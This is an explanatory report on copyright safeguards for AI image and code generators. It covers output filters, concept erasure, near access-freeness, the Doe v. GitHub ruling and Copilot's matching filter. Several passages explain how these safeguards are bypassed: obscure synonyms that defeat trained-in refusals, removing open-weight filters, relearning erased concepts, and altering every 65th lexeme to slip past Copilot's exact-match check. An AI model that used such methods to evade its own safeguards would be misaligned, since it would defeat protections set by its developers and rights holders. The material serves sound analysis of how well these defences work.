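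Unusual wording can defeat a refusal that a company has trained into the model itself. In an experiment reported in *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained image models to refuse requests for pictures of feet. The models usually refused when the prompt used the ordinary word, but all except one drew feet every time the prompt used an obscure expression instead. The experiment didn't involve copyright, but characters also have nicknames, foreign names and former names, and a developer can't test every expression a user might try.

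An output filter is the best defence against all these methods because it examines the picture rather than the prompt. But it has to recognise the character, which is harder when the character is small, partly hidden or little known.

### The cost of wrong blocks

A filter with a low error rate can still make a mistake in half of its blocks. Suppose an image generator receives 1,000,000 requests and 1% of them seek a protected character. The filter catches 95% of those requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others:

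- Of the 10,000 requests for protected characters, it blocks 9,500 and lets 500 through.
- Of the 990,000 other requests, it blocks 9,900.

The filter makes 19,400 blocks, and 51% of them are mistakes. A filter with the rates that He and colleagues measured for their language-model check would correctly block about 9,400 requests and wrongly block about 32,900, so 78% of its blocks would be mistakes. These percentages depend heavily on how many requests seek a protected character. If 10% did, the first filter would make 95,000 correct blocks and only 9,000 wrong ones.

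Measured error rates can be much higher than 1%. In the Alibaba study, a conventional filter on prompts and finished pictures blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of harmless requests, while the new system blocked or visibly altered 2.6% to 4.5%. These figures again include pornography and gore. The researchers also deliberately included some borderline harmless prompts, such as descriptions of lookalike characters, so ordinary users would probably see fewer mistakes.

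Some wrong blocks have no obvious explanation. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) reports that Google's Veo 3.1 Fast refused three requests for videos of robot arms doing simple tasks. The one refusal message it includes cited "guardrails related to third-party content". On OpenAI's forum, a user who can't draw because of a disability complained that ChatGPT had mistaken the user's own characters for somebody else's (*Image Generation Policy Limits My Creative Freedom*). Such a mistake is hard for a user to prove, since few amateurs have registered their characters.

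Filters can also block material that copyright doesn't protect, such as an artist's style. The DALL·E 3 instructions that He and colleagues adapted told the system not to imitate the style of any artist whose latest work dates from after 1912. A company may choose such a rule to avoid complaints from living artists.

Public-domain characters are difficult to filter because copyright often still protects their later versions. The Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* (1928) entered the US public domain at the start of 2024, but he lacks the white gloves that the modern version wears (He et al.). A blocklist can't separate the two versions because they share a name. The first cartoons with gloves came out a year after *Steamboat Willie*, and more copyrights expire each January, so a company has to update its filter every year to keep it accurate.

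The same problem arises with Snow White in the Alibaba study. The Brothers Grimm published her story in 1812, and anyone may draw her, but Disney owns the design from its 1937 film. The prompt classifier treats her name as that of a controlled character. The labels for finished pictures count only a near-exact likeness of the classic design, so an image check is better able to allow pictures of the Grimms' princess.

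Even a perfect image check can't determine whether a parody is fair use, because that depends on what the user does with the picture afterwards, and the filter has only the prompt and the picture. A company could ask users to state their purpose, but advertisers would soon learn to claim parody falsely. Blocking Darth Vader for everyone is safer for the company, but it also stops satirists from generating pictures of him.

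Licensed users are an easier case in principle. The studio's own design department has permission to draw the orange robot, and so does a firm that pays the studio to put it on lunchboxes. The generator's operator could attach that permission to the firm's account and switch off the filter for that character. The operator would have to confirm that the licence covers AI-generated pictures, and remove the permission when the licence expires. This is practical for a few large studios and their partners, but much less so for an illustrator who wants to let one client use her robot.

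## Removing works from a trained model

If a company publishes an image model's weights, a filter may not protect a film studio, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users could easily switch it off because the code was public too, as Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues explained in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023).

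Retraining the model without the unwanted pictures avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of computation and may not work. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 hours of processor time. On 4,703 test prompts, the model still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Concept erasure takes less computation. It edits the finished model's weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen character, style or object.

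### How concept erasure works

The erasure method that Gandikota and colleagues developed needs only the concept's name and no pictures. It uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that the software edits in about a thousand small steps. Each step has four parts:

1. The edited copy generates a partly finished picture from the name, such as "Snoopy".
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two estimates is what the name contributes.
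3. The software subtracts this difference from the empty-prompt estimate to get a target.
4. The software adjusts the edited copy so that its own estimate for the name moves closer to the target.

In the notation used earlier for guidance, where e(·) is the noise estimate for a given text, the target is:

target = e(empty) − η × (e(name) − e(empty))

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which compares a newer method with this one, describes the error as the squared difference between the edited copy's estimate and the target.

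Suppose the frozen copy estimates 0.5 for "Snoopy" and 0.3 for the empty prompt at one point in the picture. With η = 1, the target is 0.3 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. At a guidance scale of 3, the original model would use 0.3 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.9. An edited model that has reached its target, and still estimates 0.3 for the empty prompt, would use 0.3 + 3 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.3, so typing "Snoopy" would steer the picture away from Snoopy. A negative prompt can't do this when the user types the same name, and it isn't part of the weights that people download.

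The result also depends on which weights the software edits. The model's cross-attention layers connect the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. Editing only these layers erases a concept mainly when the prompt names it, and does little harm to other pictures. Editing the remaining layers erases the concept however the user words the prompt, but does more damage. Gandikota and colleagues recommended editing the cross-attention layers to remove artists' styles and the remaining layers to remove nudity. A studio that wanted a character removed would probably also prefer editing the remaining layers, since users can describe a character without naming it.

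### What erasure removes and what it damages

Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, using a separate edited model for each. On average, a classifier recognised the object in 78.2% of pictures before erasure and 12.6% afterwards. Recognition of French horns fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, but recognition of churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2% because the edited model sometimes left out the crosses and kept the building. Erasing one object also reduced recognition of the other nine, from 78.2% to 63.2% on average.

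Stronger erasure does more damage to images of unrelated objects. At an erasure strength of η = 1, the method removed 83% of nudity and reduced the recognition of ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 10, it removed 92% but reduced recognition by 34%.

The method worked well on artists' styles. Thirteen people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture came from a particular artist. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21 before erasure and 1.12 afterwards. Since copyright doesn't protect style alone, erasing a style may satisfy the artist but do little to reduce the company's legal risk.

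Later tests used harder prompts. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts. A method called MACE was the best at erasing objects that the prompt named:

| Prompt | Original model draws it | Edited model draws it |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the erased object | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Long description without the name | 76.8% | 29.5% |
| Name of an unrelated object | 94.4% | 91.6% |
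| Name of a similar object | 94.5% | 79.4% |

Erasure has the same weakness as a blocklist, since many erased objects came back when the prompt described them. Erasing an object also made the model worse at drawing other things, most of all those that looked like it, such as motorbikes after the researchers erased bicycles. If a company erased the orange robot, images of other people's robots would be the most likely to get worse.

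The copyright category in *EMMA* consists of 30 brand logos, which are mainly a matter for trademark law. Tests on characters are smaller. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) describes an attempt to erase Mario while preserving ten other characters. Its changes to two existing methods lowered an AI judge's score for Mario's identity from 12.70 to 8.60 with one method and from 11.03 to 6.00 with the other, so some pictures probably still resembled him. *GEM* (2026) describes a way to erase Stitch or Son Goku from a newer type of image model in about a minute on one processor. The researchers checked for damage to only three other characters, Pikachu, Naruto and Snoopy.

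Erasing a character takes a minute, so computing time is a minor obstacle, but a company would still have to erase thousands of characters and check what else each edit had changed. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also concluded that existing methods don't preserve the model's quality well enough. Researchers have used such different tests that their results are hard to compare, so *eval-unlearn* (2026) evaluates twelve techniques on the same nine measures.

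### Whether an erased character can return

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users couldn't get around erasure even if they had the model's weights. Li, Xiong and colleagues contradicted this in *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), which found that erased concepts can return when someone fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose, and that no existing method offers a general guarantee against relearning. They tested a gun, nudity and Van Gogh's style, but not characters.

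This weakens erasure as an answer to the claim that a model's weights contain copies. If a memorised poster reappears after training on unrelated pictures, the information was probably still in the weights. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which covers any means of reconstruction, the edited model could still be a copy of the poster. The studio would have a weaker case if the poster returned only after someone trained the model on new pictures of the robot, because those pictures could have supplied the missing details. A judge who ordered a company to alter its weights instead of destroying them would have to decide which of these tests the new weights must pass.

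Recovery of erased works matters less for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune them. Such a company can use erasure in addition to its filters.

### Near access-freeness

Erasing works from a trained model requires a list of the works to remove. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) instead proposes a mathematical guarantee, called near access-freeness, that is meant to cover every protected work in the training data at once. It builds on the rule that copyright owners must prove actual copying. If a model trained without a work would almost never produce something similar to it, a second model whose output probabilities stay close to the first's will rarely do so either.

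For each protected work, let "safe" be a model trained without it, and let p be the model that the company offers. The company's model is near access-free if, for every protected work, every prompt x and every output y:

p(y|x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y|x)

The number k, measured in bits, sets the limit: the company's model can be at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce a given output, so each extra bit doubles the limit. Suppose that, for some prompt, the safe model has a 2^−40 chance of producing a copy of the date function, or about one in a trillion. If k = 10, the company's model can be at most 1,024 times as likely to produce it, so the chance is at most 2^−30, or about one in a billion. If k = 40, the chance can be as high as 1, so the guarantee doesn't restrict copying of the function for that prompt.

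Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves and train one model on each. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. The combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output:

p(y|x) = min(q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)) / Z

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two models, and Z is the sum of all the smaller probabilities. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In an example adapted from the paper, each model has memorised one poster, and the two agree on everything else:

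| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster in the first half | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poster in the second half | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All other pictures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each model alone produces a copy half the time, but the combined model never does. The smaller of the two models' probabilities can't exceed either one, so p is at most 1/Z times q₁ and at most 1/Z times q₂. This gives k = log₂(1/Z), which is 1 in the example because Z is 0.5. The more the two models disagree, the smaller Z becomes and the weaker the guarantee.

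Image generators can produce too many different pictures to compute Z directly. Vyas and colleagues therefore also described a version that generates pictures with a model trained on all the data. It rejects any picture that this model was more than 2^k times as likely to produce as at least one of the two models trained on half the data each. They tested it on 50,000 tiny photographs, plus many copies of two added pictures. The ordinary model reproduced both pictures. With k = 500, the protected version reproduced neither in 2,000 attempts, and it rejected only 3.5% of what the ordinary model generated.

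The researchers estimated the chance of producing one particular tiny photograph by luck at about 2^−7,680, which remains negligible even when multiplied by a factor of 2^500. That estimate covers only exact copies. A character can appear in countless different pictures that might all infringe, and the chance of producing at least one of them is much higher.

### Where the guarantee fails

Famous characters break the assumption that each work appears in only one half of the data. If the orange robot is in thousands of pictures across both halves, both models learn to draw it, and taking the smaller probability hardly helps. Vyas and colleagues suggested that if a work appears in up to m training items, the developer can split the data into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part lacks the work. For a robot that appears in 100,000 pictures, a dataset of 160 million would become 100,001 parts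 of about 1,600 pictures each, far too few to train an image generator. The developer could instead put every picture of the robot in the same half, but would first have to find them all, which is as hard as deleting them.

Licensed data doesn't solve this problem either. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) applies near access-freeness to language models, using a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text. But Cohen points out in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) that a model can copy a work by learning from licensed adaptations of it.

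Cohen also proved that a model can satisfy the definition and still let users copy its training data word for word. The guarantee applies to each answer separately, and each answer may reveal up to k bits. If the date function is 1,000 characters long, it takes up about 8,000 bits, so with k = 10, a model built to leak could reveal all of it in 800 answers without breaking the limit.

The two-halves construction can fail on a single prompt, because k may differ between prompts. Suppose a user asks for a timid orange robot, which is only an idea. One model has memorised the studio's poster and always produces it, while the other has a 2^−40 chance of doing so. The smaller of the two probabilities is 2^−40 for the poster and zero for everything else. Z is also 2^−40, so dividing by Z makes the combined model produce the poster every time. For this prompt k is 40, which is too large for the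 guarantee to rule out copying.

Cohen's proofs use models designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. But some experimental evidence also counts against it. Cohen describes a test of a modified version of the method on image models. Prompting with a training picture's original caption produced a copy 0.40% of the time, and repeating the prompt and keeping the closest result raised this to 13.64%.

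Even if the mathematics worked perfectly, closeness in probability is not the legal test. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this standard is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because copyright lets new works borrow ideas, facts and, in a parody, protected expression. A model trained without a film is unlikely to produce a parody of it, so a model that has to stay close to that one is unlikely to do so either.

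The test is too lenient because a work's protected expression can reach a model through other works. A model trained on Warhol's portraits of Prince but not on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph would count as safe for the photograph, even though it could reproduce her expression. Elkin-Koren and colleagues add that this risk would remain even if Warhol's portraits were fair use.

Near access-freeness also would not give a company the defence of independent creation, because the company's actual model did train on the work. A court would consider what happened, not what another model might have done. Cohen agrees with Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who had made a similar objection, and thinks the method's only legal value is that it makes similar outputs less likely. Vyas and colleagues left open whether courts would accept their approach.

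The guarantee also doesn't cover copies in the weights. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their protected model may contain its entire training data. If a company published the two models, each trained on half the data, users could run either one alone and avoid the protection as easily as they could remove a filter.

### Cohen's clean room

Cohen's alternative is a guarantee for users who are careful not to copy. It is named after clean-room design, in which engineers write a compatible program from a description of what the original does, without seeing its code.

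Clean-room protection compares the real model with versions trained without a certain protected work or anything derived from it. β is the highest chance that a user of such a version would produce something substantially similar to a protected work missing from its training data. κ is the same user's chance of copying any protected work with the real model. The real model provides clean-room protection if every user who keeps β below a stated level also has a κ below a stated level. Both probabilities cover everything the user does with the model, including entering hundreds of prompts, so a model can't satisfy the definition by leaking a work a few bits at a time.

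Cohen proved that a developer can achieve this by meeting two conditions. The first is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that including or removing any one item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a very small allowance. The other is a "golden" dataset, in which no more than one item contains or derives from any given protected work. It could include the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. If the dataset draws on N protected works, then approximately:

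κ ≤ e^ε × N × β

Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. Even at one in a billion, with ε = 5 and 200,000 protected works, the limit on κ is about 3%. That might be acceptable for a wedding speech but not for a novel. With 10,000 works, the limit falls to about 0.15%.

A golden dataset could contain only one picture of the orange robot, so the model would learn very little about drawing it. Cohen thinks building a golden dataset large enough to train a general model from scratch is hopeless, but building one of tens of thousands of items for fine-tuning is feasible. The guarantee would then cover only the works used in fine-tuning, not those the original model had already memorised.

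In reply to Elkin-Koren and colleagues, Cohen says nobody is trying to replace copyright law with a formula. A condition can prevent infringement even if it is too strict and blocks some lawful pictures, but not if it is too lenient. The golden dataset deals with the Warhol problem by counting adaptations, but the condition is still strict, and a parody would still be hard to generate.

Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user was careful enough. Cohen therefore proposes a simpler rule, under which the company should pay for infringement if the copied work appears too often in its training data, which experts could check during a lawsuit. Under that rule, a company would almost always pay for pictures of the orange robot, but a user who unknowingly received a copy of a drawing an illustrator had posted once might get no help.

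## Open-source licences and the GitHub Copilot lawsuit

Programmers who publish open-source code let anyone copy it on certain conditions, whereas illustrators usually want to stop models from copying their drawings. In *Doe v. GitHub*, five anonymous programmers sued because GitHub Copilot can reproduce their code without meeting the licence conditions.

### What the licences require

In the Ninth Circuit's opinion, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), Judge Eric Miller described attribution as one of the most common licence conditions. Anyone who copies or adapts the code must include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. Permissive licences require little more than this, while copyleft licences also control how people may share their adaptations:

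| Licence | When the conditions apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (permissive) | Copying all or a "substantial portion" of the code | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 (permissive) | Sharing copies or adaptations | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| GPL (copyleft) | Sharing copies or adaptations | Keep the notices, offer the source code, and put the whole adapted program under the GPL |
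| AGPL (copyleft) | As for the GPL, and also letting people use an adapted version over a network | As for the GPL |

Breaking a condition of an open-source licence can amount to copyright infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company used a hobbyist's free model-railway software in a commercial product without his name or notices. The Federal Circuit held that the attribution terms limited the permission he had given, so he could sue for infringement and not only for breach of contract.

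Suppose an assistant prints the thirty-line date function without its notice, and a programmer puts it in her company's product. The function's licence is permissive, so she can fix the problem by adding the notice if she can find out whose code it is. If the function were under the GPL, she would have to remove it or release the source code of the whole product. A court would be unlikely to force the release, and more likely to award damages or order the company to stop distributing the product with the function in it.

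### Why copyright protects little of a short function

A licence condition matters under copyright law only if the user needed permission, and using a few lines of code often doesn't require it. The merger doctrine leaves much short code unprotected because there are so few ways to write it. For example, a function that adds two numbers needs a line like "return a + b", so copyright doesn't protect that line.

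For longer programs, many US courts use a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). An employee of the software company Altai had taken about 30% of a program from a competitor's code, and Altai then had other programmers rewrite those parts. To compare the rewritten program with the original, the Second Circuit worked in three steps:

1. Describe the original program at several levels, from its overall purpose down to individual lines.
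2. At each level, filter out ideas, elements that efficiency or outside standards dictate, and material in the public domain.
3. Compare what is left with the other program.

The court found that Altai's rewritten version did not infringe. Applied to the date function, the filtering step might look like this:

| Part of the function | Lines | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the date library and declaring the function | 4 | Filtered out, because the programming language dictates the form |
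| List of date formats | 10 | Filtered out, because outside standards set the formats |
| Loop that tries each format in turn | 9 | Filtered out as the obvious efficient method |
| Rules for ambiguous dates, comments and error messages | 7 | Compared |

An assistant that reproduced only the loop would copy nothing protected by copyright, but if it reproduced all thirty lines, it would copy seven that are probably protected. The author's selection of formats may also be protected, if she chose them with some creativity.

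Copying even a short piece of code can infringe copyright. In *Oracle v. Google*, a jury found in 2012 that Google had infringed by copying a nine-line function called rangeCheck, which checks that a request stays within the bounds of a list. But the two companies agreed to zero damages for it. An open-source author whose similar function was copied would spend far more on a lawsuit than she could win, and she generally couldn't sue for infringement of a US work without registering it first.

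### The complaint and the dismissals

The programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in November 2022. Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024) lists their claims, including removal of copyright management information (CMI), breach of the open-source licences, violation of a California privacy law and interference with their contracts. They did not claim ordinary copyright infringement.

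Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information (CMI), or distributing copies of works knowing that someone has removed it without permission. The person must also know, or have reason to know, that this will help or hide an infringement. The section appeals to open-source authors because most courts don't require registration, and because statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, not for each work. The complaint assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one output that violated section 1202 in three ways, which came to $9 billion at the minimum rate.

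Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in May 2023, according to *Doe 1 v. GitHub* by Knowing Machines, a research project on training data. He let the programmers pursue the licence claim and the main claims about copyright management information (CMI). Because nobody had identified a case of Copilot reproducing the plaintiffs' own code, they could seek an order against future copying but not damages.

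The programmers then added examples of Copilot producing code like theirs. The examples differed slightly from the originals, and in January 2024 Tigar dismissed the CMI claims because, in his view, section 1202(b) covered only identical copies. The programmers tried again, citing research on memorisation. Tigar noted that the same research had found that Copilot rarely produced memorised code unless the user supplied a long excerpt from the training data. On 24 June 2024 he dismissed the CMI claims for good.

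### Whether the copy must be identical

Sinatra (2024), in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, explains Tigar's identicality requirement, under which the work that allegedly lost its CMI must be identical to the original. In September 2024, Tigar allowed an appeal on this point before the rest of the case was over. It was one of the first AI questions that a trial judge had sent to an appeals court this way, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Mealey's reported that the Ninth Circuit accepted the appeal on 19 December 2024.

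A strict identicality rule is easy to evade, because someone could copy the date function, delete the author's name, rename one variable and escape liability. The list of briefs in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* shows that the Authors Guild and several publishers' associations backed the programmers. Publishers have the same interest, because the rule could also exempt a chatbot's copy of an article with a few words changed.

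The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported the companies on this point. EFF argued that section 1202 covers removing CMI from existing works, not leaving it out of new ones. It warned that the programmers' reading would create a "freestanding right of attribution", which Congress never enacted for code. A programmer who wrote a function similar to someone else's might then face a claim for not naming that person, even if the function didn't infringe copyright.

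The programmers answered in their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025) that they were not seeking a general right of attribution and that they did allege removal from an existing work. EFF's example also omits the statute's requirement that the removal be intentional, which a programmer who had never seen the other function could not meet. The risk is greater for people who knowingly adapt existing code, since a court might treat every missing notice as a removal. Authors Alliance (2025) proposed a middle position, with section 1202(b) covering exact copies and large excerpts but not new adaptations.

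### The Ninth Circuit's decision

At the hearing on 11 February 2026, Judge Miller doubted that the programmers had suffered any injury. He told their lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, that they needed a "nonspeculative, realistic possibility" that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution, Courthouse News reported. But on 16 September, Miller wrote for all three judges that the programmers had shown a substantial risk of injury, which gave them standing, the right to bring the claim in federal court. The programmers had cited "essentially verbatim" copies of their own code and alleged that such copying increases as models grow.

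The programmers still lost. The judges held that a plaintiff must allege that the defendant removed or altered copyright management information "from copies of existing protected works", and that showing a similar work lacks the notice isn't enough. They reasoned that Copilot doesn't remove notices because it creates new works that never contained them.

The ruling distinguishes between removing copyright management information (CMI) from a copy and producing a new copy without it. Cutting the author's name off a photocopied page removes CMI, while writing the page out from memory without the name does not, although that copy may infringe copyright. Copilot is closer to the second case because it builds each answer token by token and starts without a notice.

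This is harder to accept when the model has memorised a function word for word. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, its weights then contain a copy of the function, and the output reproduces an existing work. But even on that view, somebody must have separated the code from its notice. If the notice is missing because the training software split the file into segments or the developers cleaned the data, the removal happened during training, not when Copilot answered the user.

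Panuccio told the judges that the companies had trained their programs "to ignore or remove the CMI". The judges refused to consider this "input" theory because the programmers had forfeited it by not giving enough notice that they wanted to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. Another plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit can therefore still argue that stripping notices from training data violates section 1202(b).

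Mullin, writing for EFF, called the decision a big win for programmers and internet users. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that had also filed a brief for the companies, was more cautious. In CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), John Lee wrote that the decision is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code, because similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI. So the test no longer depends only on whether the copy is identical. A programmer would have a much stronger claim if, for example, internal records showed that a model had produced her notice and the company's software had deleted it before the user saw the answer.

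The decision also leaves the purpose of section 1202 in dispute. In *Beyond Infringement*, a student article in the *Stanford Law Review*, Bersh (2026) reads the section as requiring people who copy a work to copy its CMI too, so that later users know the terms. If Copilot prints a function without its licence, users don't learn those terms, whether or not anyone removed the licence from a file. The Ninth Circuit's reading follows the words "remove or alter" more closely but does little to inform later users.

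### What remains of the case

The appeal concerned only the DMCA claim, so two contract claims remain before Judge Tigar. The programmers say that the companies broke the open-source licences, and that GitHub broke its own policies by selling users' code as part of Copilot.

Unlike OpenAI, GitHub can defend itself against the licence claim by arguing that it never relied on the open-source licences. Programmers who upload code to GitHub also accept its terms of service, which give it separate permission to store and process the code. But those terms also bar GitHub from selling users' content, which is the basis of the other claim. Tigar would have to decide whether charging for a model trained on the code counts as selling the code.

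Damages are a problem for both contract claims. The programmers gave their code away, so they lost no sales, and contract law has no equivalent of the DMCA's minimum of $2,500 per violation. An order requiring Copilot to show notices might be more useful to them than damages.

The programmers normally had 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing. News coverage doesn't mention a request, but they may have made one. If they didn't, they have until mid-December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

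The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether training Copilot on public code was fair use, or whether any of its outputs infringed copyright. An author who has registered her code could still sue for ordinary infringement over a close copy, if enough of the copied code remained after a court excluded the parts that copyright doesn't protect. GitHub offers a filter that checks for suggestions matching public code, which could reduce the number of such copies.

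### Notices removed from training data

Plaintiffs in other cases have argued the input theory from the start, with mixed results. Two judges in the same New York courthouse disagreed about whether news publishers could bring it against OpenAI. In 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed a suit by the news site Raw Story, ruling that removing copyright management information (CMI) from articles in a private training set had caused no concrete harm. Judge Jed Rakoff let a similar claim by The Intercept proceed. The Intercept had named the programs it said OpenAI used to extract the text of articles without their authors' names and copyright notices.

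According to Barry Sookman (2025), Judge Stein, who is handling the larger group of suits against OpenAI, also accepted in December 2025 that publishers can state a claim for intentional removal of CMI. He decided only that the allegations, if true, were sufficient. The publishers still have to prove that OpenAI removed the CMI deliberately and had reason to know that this would help or hide infringement.

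In *Kadrey*, the authors alleged that Meta had stripped copyright notices from books before training on them. Their claim failed because it required a link to infringement. Judge Chhabria ruled in 2025 that because the training was fair use, there was no infringement for the removal to help or hide. Under that reasoning, a developer that wins on fair use also defeats the CMI claim, which makes section 1202 much less useful as an alternative to an infringement suit.

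Courts have also dismissed CMI claims about images. Judge Orrick dismissed the artists' CMI claims against Stability AI and the other image companies in August 2024, relying partly on the identicality rule. In 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action by a Los Angeles 3D artist who said that Meta had removed CMI from art it used to train AI. The judge let the artist amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

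One day after the Ninth Circuit's ruling in Doe v. GitHub, Anthropic cited it against music publishers who accuse the company of removing copyright management information (CMI) from song lyrics, as PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports. Judge Eumi Lee had scheduled a hearing on both sides' motions for 21 October. The ruling should help Anthropic with any claim about lyrics that its chatbot produced without credits, but much less if the publishers can show that Anthropic's software deleted the credits from the training files.

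### Whether copyleft reaches the model

Some supporters of copyleft think a developer should have to release a model trained on GPL code under the GPL, like a program that includes such code. The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* made the related complaint that the attribution their licences require was missing from the models as well as the outputs. No US court appears to have accepted that a licence extends to a model in this way.

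The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that enforces copyleft licences, urged developers to leave GitHub in 2022. It asked why Microsoft had not trained Copilot on the code of Windows and Office if training on any code was lawful. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, had said in 2021 that training on public data was fair use and that the output belonged to the user, as a compiler's output does. Julia Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigned for copyright reform, also defended Copilot, arguing that copyleft supporters would harm their own cause by demanding stronger copyright, because free software depends on programmers being able to reuse ideas and small pieces of code.

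The wording of the GPL favours AI developers. Version 3 defines a modified work as one that copies or adapts the original in a way that requires copyright permission. If training is fair use, the developer needs no permission, so the GPL's conditions do not apply. The argument that copyleft applies to a model is strongest when the model has memorised a substantial GPL program, because its weights may then contain a copy.

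A Ninth Circuit decision about business software also makes it harder to argue that any model trained on a program is a derivative work of it. A trial judge had held that programs written by the support company Rimini Street were derivative works of Oracle's software because they worked only with that software. The appeals court rejected this reasoning, as Fenwick explains. A developer can therefore argue that a model isn't a derivative work of a program it was trained on unless it contains some of that program's protected code.

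Even a model that did contain GPL code might not have to be released. The GPL requires source code to be shared when someone distributes the program, and many companies keep their weights on their own servers. The AGPL also covers use over a network, so programmers who use it for their code would have a better argument against a hosted assistant. A company that publishes its weights would have to work out what counts as a model's "source code", which the GPL defines as the preferred form for making changes. Developers often change a model by training its weights further, but a programmer who wanted to remove one function might need the training data.

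A model trained on all public code couldn't comply with every copyleft licence. Some programs are available only under version 2 of the GPL and others only under version 3, and each version requires a combined work to be licensed under that version alone. If both licences applied to the model, the developer could not comply with one without breaking the other. The developer would need separate permission from the programs' authors or have to train a new model without their code.

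## How code assistants detect copied code

GitHub, Amazon and Google compare their assistants' suggestions with public code to help programmers avoid copied code or find its author. They either hide the matches or show where else the code appears. Their tools are best at catching long exact copies, and a few changes can be enough for a copy to go undetected. Several of GitHub's coding agents, which write and edit whole programs, can't block matches.

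### Matching in fixed windows

GitHub Copilot's filter compares lexemes, the smallest meaningful units of source code, such as a name, operator or bracket. The line "return a + b" has four. A filter of this kind works in four steps:

1. It splits the suggestion into lexemes and ignores spaces and line breaks.
2. It slides a window of fixed length over the suggestion, one lexeme at a time.
3. It looks up each window in an index of public code.
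4. If the index contains a window, it blocks the suggestion or shows it with a source and licence.

Copilot's filter blocks a suggestion if 65 or more lexemes (about 150 characters) match public code, according to Salva's *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot*. GitHub explains that the filter also checks about 150 characters of the surrounding code, so a short suggestion can complete a match that began in code already in the file.

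A suggestion of n lexemes contains n − 64 windows of 65 consecutive lexemes, so a function of 130 lexemes contains 66. If the assistant reproduces the whole function but changes the 65th lexeme, a variable name, the first 65 windows all include the change and no longer match. Only the last window, from lexeme 66 to lexeme 130, still matches the original. Variables usually appear more than once, and a second change anywhere in the last window would remove that match too. A copy of any length can pass an exact filter if every 65th lexeme is different, even though more than 98% of it is identical to the original.

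Copilot may catch some of these copies, because its block setting also hides what GitHub calls "a near match". The company doesn't define the term there.

The threshold also has little connection to copyright law. A jury found that Google had copied the nine-line rangeCheck function from Oracle, but that function has about 63 lexemes, so a suggestion containing only that code would fall just short of a match.

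### Copies that exact matching misses

Users can get altered copies without trying to evade the filter. An assistant often adapts names to the user's file, so it may reproduce memorised code with new variable names. Translating a function from Python into JavaScript changes so many lexemes that a window of 65 is unlikely to match, although the translation may still be an adaptation that needs the author's permission.

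*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito et al., 2022) tested a perfect filter for exact copies. During generation, the filter stopped the model from completing any sequence of a fixed length from the training data. The model still produced near copies that differed in spacing, capitalisation or a few words. The researchers also got Copilot to produce recognisable training code with its filter switched on by changing the style of the code in the prompt.

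Tim Davis, who writes software for sparse matrices, reported a similar failure that October. In a post cited in *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), he complained that Copilot was producing "large chunks of my copyrighted code" with public code blocked. Both reports concern Copilot as it was in 2022, and GitHub has since changed the models and the filter.

### Storing billions of windows

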